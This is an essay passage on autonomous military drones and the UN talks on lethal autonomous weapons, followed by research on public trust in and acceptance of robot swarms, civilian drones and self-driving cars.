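Military drones raise the same problems when people launch them to kill. In June 2026 a report emerged that Ukrainian forces had used ten fully autonomous drones against Russian soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024. Drone-maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that there was no connection to the drones and no video to watch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). People later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

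The evidence for the drones' autonomy is thin. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traces the claim to Kokhanovskyy and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Ukraine officially prohibits using AI in the final stage of an attack. The article calls the drones a small swarm but describes no coordination between them, so they may have been ten separate machines searching the same area.

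Investigators have physical evidence about another attack, in which a single Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators found an Nvidia computing module and readable object-recognition software in the wreckage. The drone had no link to an operator. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

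Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that existing law handles such deaths badly because the operators chose a type of target, not a victim, and international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. Defenders of existing law reply that whoever deploys a weapon remains responsible for its effects and for taking precautions. This reply is convincing when the launch was reckless, because investigators do not need to know what a drone's camera detected to judge the decision to send it unsupervised near civilians. It is weaker when the commander took sensible precautions and the drone failed in a way nobody foresaw. If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, there is little doubt about intent in the soldiers' deaths near Bakhmut, because the people who launched the drones expected them to kill everyone they found.

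### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the convention's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, provisionally characterised a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The group debated what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" should mean, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). A United Nations (2026) transcript records that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

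The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The expert group instead has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide later whether to make it binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

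The final wording goes slightly further than the group's previous mandate, which was to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument (United Nations, 2025). The group must now "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions", and that both had disappeared from the draft by 3.30 on the last morning. Løvold, who favours a treaty, considers the result non-committal. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called it a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. A single state can still block such rules under the consensus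 rule.

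## Public trust and acceptance of networked vehicles and drones

Most people affected by a swarm will never operate it or help write its rules. They may work beside it, live under its flight path or need it to find them. *Trust* is willingness to rely on a system, and *acceptance* is willingness to have it used, including near oneself. Someone may accept a police drone overhead without trusting it, or trust the maps a swarm makes but not want it above their garden. Experiments on groups of robots have mostly measured trust and related impressions, while large surveys have measured acceptance of drones in general.

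### How people judge a swarm they can watch

*Towards Understanding the Impact of Swarm Motion on Human Trust* (Abu-Aisheh, Suneesh and colleagues, 2025) examines trust in a robot swarm that runs a cloakroom, the kind of swarm that blocked a fire exit in safety tests. In 20 trials, people new to swarms used the cloakroom while the robots moved either in a grid-like pattern or in a looser, adaptive one. The researchers controlled for performance, gave participants questionnaires and tracked their eye movements. Motion affected how predictable the swarm seemed, but performance and reliability mattered more for trust.

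The study provides better evidence about motion than about performance. If both versions of the swarm performed equally well, participants never compared a good swarm with a bad one, so the finding about performance must come from correlations between their ratings. Twenty trials may also be too few to detect a modest effect of motion.

In *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm*, Miyauchi, Groß and Chen (2026) tested a much wider range of behaviour. Psychologists have found that people judge one another largely on warmth, meaning friendly and helpful intentions, and on competence. The researchers asked whether people judge swarms in the same way. They simulated ten small robots searching a 1.5-metre-square arena for a hidden target area that all of them had to reach. When a robot found the target, it kept exploring and broadcast the target's location to nearby robots for a set time before moving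 there. Combining five speeds, five separation distances and five broadcast times gave 125 teams. Ninety people recruited online each watched 15 teams and rated them on seven-point scales, so each team received about 11 sets of ratings.

People rated teams that broadcast for longer as warmer, by an estimated 0.043 points per second, or about 0.7 points between no broadcast and the longest one, 16 seconds. They rated teams that spread out more as more competent, by about 0.6 points between the smallest and largest distances. The robots' speed had no significant effect on either rating. *Human Perceptions of Warmth and Competence in Swarm Robot Behavior* (2026), an earlier report on the same 90 people, notes that wider spacing was also associated with better performance, so the competence ratings partly reflected a real advantage.

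The participants also rated how much they would want each team as teammates. The researchers put three predictors of this preference on a common scale to compare them. Competence was the strongest, with a coefficient of 0.92, followed by warmth at 0.74 and the team's actual completion time at 0.12. The researchers conclude that social impressions matter more than performance, which seems to contradict the cloakroom study.

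The contradiction is smaller than it looks. Participants rated how "capable, effective, and intelligent" the robots were, and someone who has just watched a team finish quickly will probably call it effective. The analysis counts that part of the effect of speed under competence. The figure of 0.12 covers only what completion time adds beyond its influence on competence ratings, so it understates the importance of performance. The studies also measured different things, since a person can enjoy working with a friendly team and still rely on a faster one.

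Observers took long broadcasts as a sign that the robots were helping one another. This effect is more troubling for designers because a company could make its robots keep broadcasting after they all know the location, which might make the swarm seem warmer without helping anyone.

### Taking part instead of watching

In a follow-up, Miyauchi and colleagues brought 16 people into the laboratory to steer one robot while the other nine ran by themselves. Each person played 20 rounds of up to a minute and earned 50 pence for each successful one. The teams came from four groups, based on how the online observers had rated them:

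| Observers' rating of the group | Operators' warmth rating | Operators' competence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and competent | 5.01 | 5.91 |
| Cold but competent | 3.90 | 5.09 |
| Warm but less competent | 5.18 | 4.30 |
| Cold and less competent | 4.38 | 4.59 |

The operators broadly agreed with the observers, but they rated the best group lower and the worst group higher. Miyauchi and colleagues attribute the difference to taking part. Some of it may be regression to the mean. The researchers had picked teams partly for their high or low average ratings, and with only about 11 ratings per team, those averages partly reflect luck. New observers would probably also have given less extreme ratings. Separating the two explanations would require new observers and new operators to rate the same teams.

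### When one drone lets the others down

When one of several drones fails, operators may keep judging each drone by its own record (component-specific trust) or lose some trust in all of them (system-wide trust). In *Trustworthy UAV relationships*, Parnell, Fischer and colleagues call the second pattern the "pull-down effect", a term from work by Keller and Rice in 2010, and cite a realistic study of several drones by Walliser and colleagues that also found it.

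In an online experiment, *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* varied how badly some members of a swarm had degraded. People said they would rely less on a more degraded swarm, even after the analysis controlled for how many targets the swarm reached, so they were reacting to more than its results. Participants reported only their intentions, and they might act differently with a real task.

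Experience may weaken the effect. According to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, experienced pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones. In interviews with six drone operators, Parnell and colleagues also found that past experience was important to trust. Members of the public who see a drone crash on the news have no such experience.

When one drone fails, it is sometimes reasonable to trust the whole group less. Suppose ten drones have just received a software update, and the operator thinks there is a 5% chance that the update is faulty. With a faulty update, each drone fails on half its flights, and with a good one, on 2%. Before any drone flies, each has a 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 4.4% chance of failing on its first flight. If one drone then fails, the chance that the update is faulty rises to 0.025/(0.025 + 0.019) = 57%, and the chance that the next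 drone fails rises to about 29%. The operator should therefore trust the other nine much less. If the first drone failed because it hit a bird, the failure isn't evidence of a faulty update and gives the operator no reason to trust the others less.

A swarm's coordination can also spread faults. In many flocking programs, each drone sets its velocity to the average of its own and its neighbours'. Suppose five drones are flying at 10 metres per second and a sixth can reach only 4. If all six are in contact and nothing else corrects them, the healthy drones slow to 9 metres per second after one update and about 8.2 after two. If the healthy drones give the faulty one a fifth of the normal weight, they slow only to about 9.8 metres per second and then 9.5.

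Pang and Liu (2020), in *Trust-Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System*, used this kind of weighting to contain a fault. They simulated six drones, one with a damaged motor, and showed videos of them to 50 people recruited online. In one task the drones moved between two inspection areas, and in the other they diverted to a car accident. The viewers rated their trust in the swarm from 1 to 5:

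| Task | Fault spreads | Fault contained |
|---|---|---|
| Moving between inspection areas | 1.94 | 3.83 |
| Diverting to an accident | 2.18 | 4.08 |

These are large differences, and the drones did keep closer to their course when the program limited the fault. The viewers' trust rose because the swarm behaved better, without any apology or reassurance. But the viewers were poor at finding the cause. In the first task, only 11% picked out the faulty drone directly, while 51% identified the part of the swarm it was in. On average, they still rated finding the fault closer to "easy" than to "neutral". An operator who is confident about the wrong drone could send home a healthy one and leave the faulty one in the air.

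### What workers want from a swarm

In *Mutual Shaping in Swarm Robotics*, Carrillo-Zapata, Milner and colleagues (2020) asked 37 people in three sectors what they would want from a swarm in their own jobs, which videos of simulated drones do not reveal. They held focus groups with 23 members of fire and rescue services in Britain and Spain, interviewed people who organise storage in places such as a supermarket, a food bank and a museum, and held two sessions with six bridge engineers and inspectors.

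After the sessions, 20 of the 23 firefighters thought robots would be very or extremely useful, and all but one said they were very or extremely likely to accept a robot's help. They preferred robots that gather information, for instance by mapping a building or finding casualties, to robots that put out fires. Fifteen chose partial autonomy over full autonomy or full human control. One worry was that a robot might open a window, letting in oxygen and changing how the fire behaved. They wanted a person to be responsible for such decisions.

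They also set conditions for trusting a swarm. It must be reliable, quick to set up and unable to get in the way of firefighters or casualties, and it must give them clear information instead of raw data. It must also store its data with timestamps, because fire services investigate their own operations. One participant thought a swarm would get only one chance, saying "the first time it fails that's it". If that is typical, one bad trial could destroy more trust within a fire service than several good ones would build.

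The people who handled stock wanted efficient storage above all, and most also wanted the system to sort items and check the inventory automatically. Across the three sectors, people were generally positive about swarms that collect information or automate simple jobs, and preferred to keep a human involved in decisions.

The researchers also explained swarms during these sessions, which may have influenced the participants' answers. The number of participants who thought that many robots would be more useful than one or a few rose from three before the firefighters' sessions to ten afterwards. They may have learned about real advantages of a swarm, such as having spare robots when one fails, or they may have been agreeing with their hosts. People who accept an invitation to discuss robots are also likely to be more interested in them than their colleagues are.

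Much less is known about the wider public's attitudes to swarms as products. Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had properly investigated them. The closest figure they could cite came from a 2017 European survey, in which 37% of respondents felt uncomfortable with robots assisting them at work, though that question was not about swarms.

### Drone acceptance in six European countries

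Far more people have answered questions about drones. Stolz, Papenfuß and colleagues (2024), in *Harmonized Skies*, surveyed 2,998 people aged 18 to 65 in six countries in April and May 2022. They told participants that the questions were about battery-powered civilian drones between 50 centimetres and 2 metres in size, which a person controls from the ground or which fly a pre-planned route. These are the average answers, where 7 is the most positive attitude, the strongest approval or the greatest concern:

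| Country | General attitude | Approval of public and civil uses | Approval of private and commercial uses | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 5.64 | 5.88 | 5.18 | 4.40 |
| Spain | 5.46 | 5.74 | 4.74 | 4.84 |
| Czech Republic | 4.84 | 5.74 | 4.64 | 4.63 |
| Germany | 4.68 | 5.46 | 4.17 | 4.94 |
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 5.40 | 4.32 | 4.96 |
| Austria | 4.54 | 5.50 | 4.12 | 4.85 |

Approval depended more on purpose than on nationality. Public and civil uses, such as disaster management, research and medical flights, had an approval score of 5.40 in the least enthusiastic country, while private and commercial uses, such as parcel delivery and hobby flying, scored 5.18 in the most enthusiastic one.

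Participants worried most that drones would violate their privacy or help criminals, and least about noise. In every country, "privacy" was the word they used most when describing their concerns freely. They were clearly positive only about flights over uninhabited areas, and their approval fell below the midpoint of the scale for medium-sized and big cities. The question about where drones fly did not mention a purpose, so the answers are weak evidence of whether city residents would object to a drone search after an earthquake.

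Some of these attitudes were not firmly held. Stolz and colleagues asked about general attitudes at the beginning and end of the drone questions, and the average rose slightly, from 4.99 to 5.11. In the United Kingdom it rose from 4.67 to 5.03, although respondents had only answered questions about what drones do and what might go wrong. Knowledge of drones, interest in technology and age were the best predictors of acceptance. The link with knowledge does not prove that teaching people about drones would increase acceptance, because people who already like drones have more reason to learn about them.

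Upadrasta and Leitner's smaller survey, *Public's Perspective on Civil Drones*, had similar results. It covered 601 people in 2022, mainly in Germany, Austria, France, Greece and Turkey. Respondents worried most about misuse and the invasion of private spaces. They supported emergency and humanitarian flights and opposed hobby flights most strongly. The opposition to hobby flights came mainly from people who had never used a drone. Respondents expected significantly smaller benefits for society and the environment than for the economy.

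Support for emergency drones may also be less informed than it seems. CORDIS's *How does the public view drones* describes 12 focus groups that a project on drones for emergencies held in six countries. Most participants did not know that emergency services could use drones, and those who knew something about drones associated them with amateur photography, toys or the military.

### Purpose and operator

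UCP Knowledge Network's *Insights into Drone Acceptance and Best Practices to Enhance Legitimacy* summarises a review of 34 European research articles from 2015 to 2025, together with nine interviews with experts in Austria, Poland and Sweden. The review found that the type of operator was decisive, with people accepting drones from fire brigades and healthcare providers far more readily than drones from private firms or strangers. Emergency services therefore fly branded drones, wear uniforms or high-visibility vests, and hold open days.

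Specialists show a similar pattern. Between March and May 2023, Wang, Mutzner and Blanchet surveyed 117 people who worked with or studied drones in Switzerland (*We Need Time…*, 2025). Respondents trusted rescue services, scientific organisations and non-governmental organisations most, and private hobbyists least. They strongly approved of using drones to find victims at a fire and to map the ground after a landslide, but were more critical of using them to monitor protests.

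This evidence doesn't clearly separate the effect of the operator from the effect of the purpose. Comparing firefighters on a rescue mission with hobbyists flying for fun changes both at once. Researchers could separate the two by asking one group about a fire brigade mapping a flood, a second about a company mapping the same flood, and two more about the same operators filming an advertisement. The distinction matters for mixed groups of drones. If a fire service borrows 20 drones from a delivery company, public approval might depend on the purpose of the flight or on the company whose logo the drones carry.

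A swarm's purpose can also change during a flight. Drones that map a flood in the morning could monitor a protest in the afternoon with the same cameras. Residents who agreed to the flood mapping have not agreed to the monitoring, and they cannot tell from the ground which one the drones are doing.

The Swiss experts' views on automation also depended on the task. They endorsed full automation for measuring air quality but wanted a human pilot or observer for monitoring protests. For finding victims, they accepted flights beyond the pilot's sight but still wanted human control. Yet when 88 of them ranked eight general factors in acceptance, human control came seventh, with an average rank of 5.8. Safety came first (2.6), followed by the drone's application (3.4), privacy (3.6) and regulation (4.5). Researchers who ask only whether human control matters in general could therefore miss the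 cases in which people insist on it.

### From single drones to coordinated groups

For *Trusting the Sky!*, Wang (2025) interviewed 25 Swiss experts between August and October 2023. The experts said that swarms were the most common of the public fears they blamed on the media, because people imagine drones flying everywhere without boundaries. This evidence is second-hand, and Wang points out that the experts may take too negative a view of the public, since they are usually the ones who receive the complaints.

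If they are right, surveys about drones in general may overstate how readily people would accept a swarm. The studies differ in what they asked people to judge:

| Study | People | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| Abu-Aisheh and colleagues | Novices, in 20 trials | A cloakroom swarm |
| Miyauchi and colleagues | 90 observers and 16 operators | Simulated swarms of ten robots |
| Pang and Liu | 50 online viewers | Six simulated drones flying together |
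| Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues | 37 workers | Imagined swarms in their own jobs |
| Stolz and colleagues | 2,998 members of the public | Civilian drones in general |
| Upadrasta and Leitner | 601 members of the public | Civilian drones in general |
| Wang and colleagues | 117 experts | Urban drones in general |

The surveys large enough to compare countries cover drones in general, and the studies of coordinated groups have at most 90 participants. A resident's opinion of a single drone is not enough to predict how that person would feel about 30 drones that share footage. Each drone might film a street for only a few seconds, but together they could follow someone across a town. However, a coordinated group might need fewer flights than several operators working separately, which would reduce noise and the number of cameras overhead. Researchers could test how these possibilities affect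 acceptance by describing the same search as the work of one drone, 30 separate drones or a coordinated group of 30.

Passengers who are comfortable in a self-driving car may still object to it sharing their route with every other car nearby, as the German ethics commission feared.

### Surveys on cars that sacrifice their passengers

None of these swarm studies varied the robots' ethical rules or what participants heard about such rules. The best-known evidence on whether ethical rules affect acceptance comes from studies of single cars. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, reports six online surveys of 1,928 people in the United States.

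In one survey, 76% of respondents thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But on a scale from 0 to 100, the median likelihood of buying a car was 19 if it would sacrifice the buyer and a family member to save more people, compared with 50 if it protected its passengers. In another survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car fell from 59 to 21 if a law required it to minimise deaths.

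This gap between what people approve of and what they would buy leads to both the prisoner's dilemma over ethics settings and the worry that a mandate would put buyers off.

Later work suggests that the gap depends partly on how researchers ask the question. In experiments by Rose Martin, Petko Kusev and Paul van Schaik (2021), people were more willing to buy a car that minimises deaths when the scenario led them to consider the positions of both the passengers and the pedestrians. This is compatible with the original finding, since car advertisements are unlikely to ask buyers to imagine themselves as pedestrians.

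A bigger limitation is that nobody in these surveys bought a car. The scenarios focused respondents on a choice between certain deaths, which drivers almost never face, whereas real buyers also consider price, comfort and the ordinary risk of a crash. The results are good evidence that people hold two conflicting attitudes, but weak evidence of how many would refuse to buy.

The surveys also provide little evidence about attitudes to groups of vehicles. One car's rule for sacrificing its own passenger can be described in a sentence, but in a joint manoeuvre the passenger's risk also depends on other cars, and a buyer might want to know whether those cars follow the same rule. People might accept a rule that binds every car even if they would reject it for theirs alone. The 2016 surveys count against this possibility, since the prospect of a law made people less willing to buy, though the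 law they imagined was about the same stark choice between lives.

### What people say and what they do

Vehicles can also explain why they act as they do, but the explanations people prefer are not always the safest. Jeamin Koo and colleagues (2015) put 64 people in a driving simulator with a car that braked automatically. The car told drivers what it was doing, why, both or neither. Drivers preferred hearing only the reason, such as an obstacle ahead. Those who heard both drove most safely but felt worse about it. A company that chose its messages by customer satisfaction would therefore have chosen the less safe option.

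The explanations came from one car and described hazards rather than ethical principles. A swarm's actions would be harder to explain, since one drone may act because of messages from a dozen others. A firefighter who asked for clear, digested information would need a summary rather than every message.

People may also follow a machine more than they should. UC Merced's *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* describes an experiment in which participants saw targets marked as friend or foe, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them, and they could change their answer. The researchers concluded that people trusted the robot too much. A human-looking robot influenced them only slightly more than a box-like one did, so making the robot look less human would not have solved the problem.

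This matters for the firefighters' wish to keep a person in charge. A person who usually defers to the swarm's recommendation has formal control but adds little protection, even if their presence reassures the public.

### Warranted trust and mere acceptance

Parnell and colleagues use the engineer Thomas Sheridan's distinction between trust, which is a person's subjective judgement, and trustworthiness, which is an objective property of the system. Trust is warranted when it follows trustworthiness, as it did in the experiment with the damaged motor, where people trusted the swarm more when it flew better.

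Other ways of gaining trust need not make a device safer. One of the experts Wang interviewed said that people automatically consider a certified device safer. Another said that people trust an aircraft more with a pilot on board, even though somebody on the ground could do the same job. These too are opinions that Wang did not test. If the first expert is right, the public would trust a certified device just as much if the certificate required only a form and a fee, although the extra trust would be deserved only if it required demanding tests.

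Some experts suggested starting with emergency flights so that people get used to drones, then moving on to other uses. One objected that emergencies are special and a poor basis for arguing for drones in general. The objection is strong because familiarity can increase acceptance of commercial flights without making them safer or more private. Wang argues more generally that a technology can be socially accepted without being ethically acceptable, and that policies aimed only at acceptance tend to favor whatever meets the least opposition.

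Too little trust can do harm as well. Winfield and colleagues list lost trust and inappropriate trust among the risks of a swarm that detects water pollution. False alarms could cause panic, and missed pollution could lead people to ignore the swarm when it was right. Designers and regulators should aim for people to trust a swarm in the conditions where it works and doubt it elsewhere. An average trust score cannot show whether they have succeeded, because it could be the same for people who trust every swarm moderately and people who trust only the good ones.

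### An experiment that would test an ethical framework

To test whether an ethical framework earns warranted trust in a swarm, researchers would have to vary the swarm's behavior separately from what people are told about it. Participants could supervise a simulated swarm searching a flooded town. The rule might be that no street waits more than 20 minutes for a search. The swarm would follow the rule for half the participants and leave the outlying streets until last for the other half. Within each half, some people would read the rule beforehand, some would also read that an independent body had certified it, and the rest would read a neutral description of the same length. Everyone could watch the same kind of map and take control of the swarm for a small deduction from their payment.

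The main measure would be behaviour, namely whether each person left the swarm in control. Here are two invented results, with the certified group left out for simplicity:

| | Swarm follows the rule | Swarm breaks the rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral description | 60% leave it in control | 40% | 20 points |
| Rule disclosed, first possible result | 75% | 55% | 20 points |
| Rule disclosed, second possible result | 75% | 25% | 50 points |

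In the first result, reading the rule makes people rely more on both swarms, including the one that neglects the outlying streets, but doesn't help them tell the two apart. In the second, people learn from the rule what to look for, and they take control when the swarm breaks it. A questionnaire given only to people with the well-behaved swarm would not detect this difference, since 75% of them leave it in control in both results.

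The researchers would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% at the usual 5% significance level. Three descriptions and two kinds of behaviour make six groups, or about 900 people. That is far more than the 16 operators in the warmth study but many fewer than the European survey reached.

To test whether the group itself matters, some participants could see the same flight paths but be told that the drones were working separately. In another version, one drone would break the rule while the rest followed it. If people then took control of every drone, the pull-down effect would apply to ethical failures as well as broken motors. Whether that reaction was justified would depend on whether the other drones ran the same program.

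Supervising a simulated swarm is different from living under a real one. Researchers could follow the simulation with a field study in a town that was already planning drone flights. They could randomly assign streets to receive either the rule or a neutral leaflet, then record how many households objected, complained or asked for the flights to stop. Comparing those records with the same residents' answers to a survey taken before the flights would show how well stated acceptance predicts what people do once the drones arrive.
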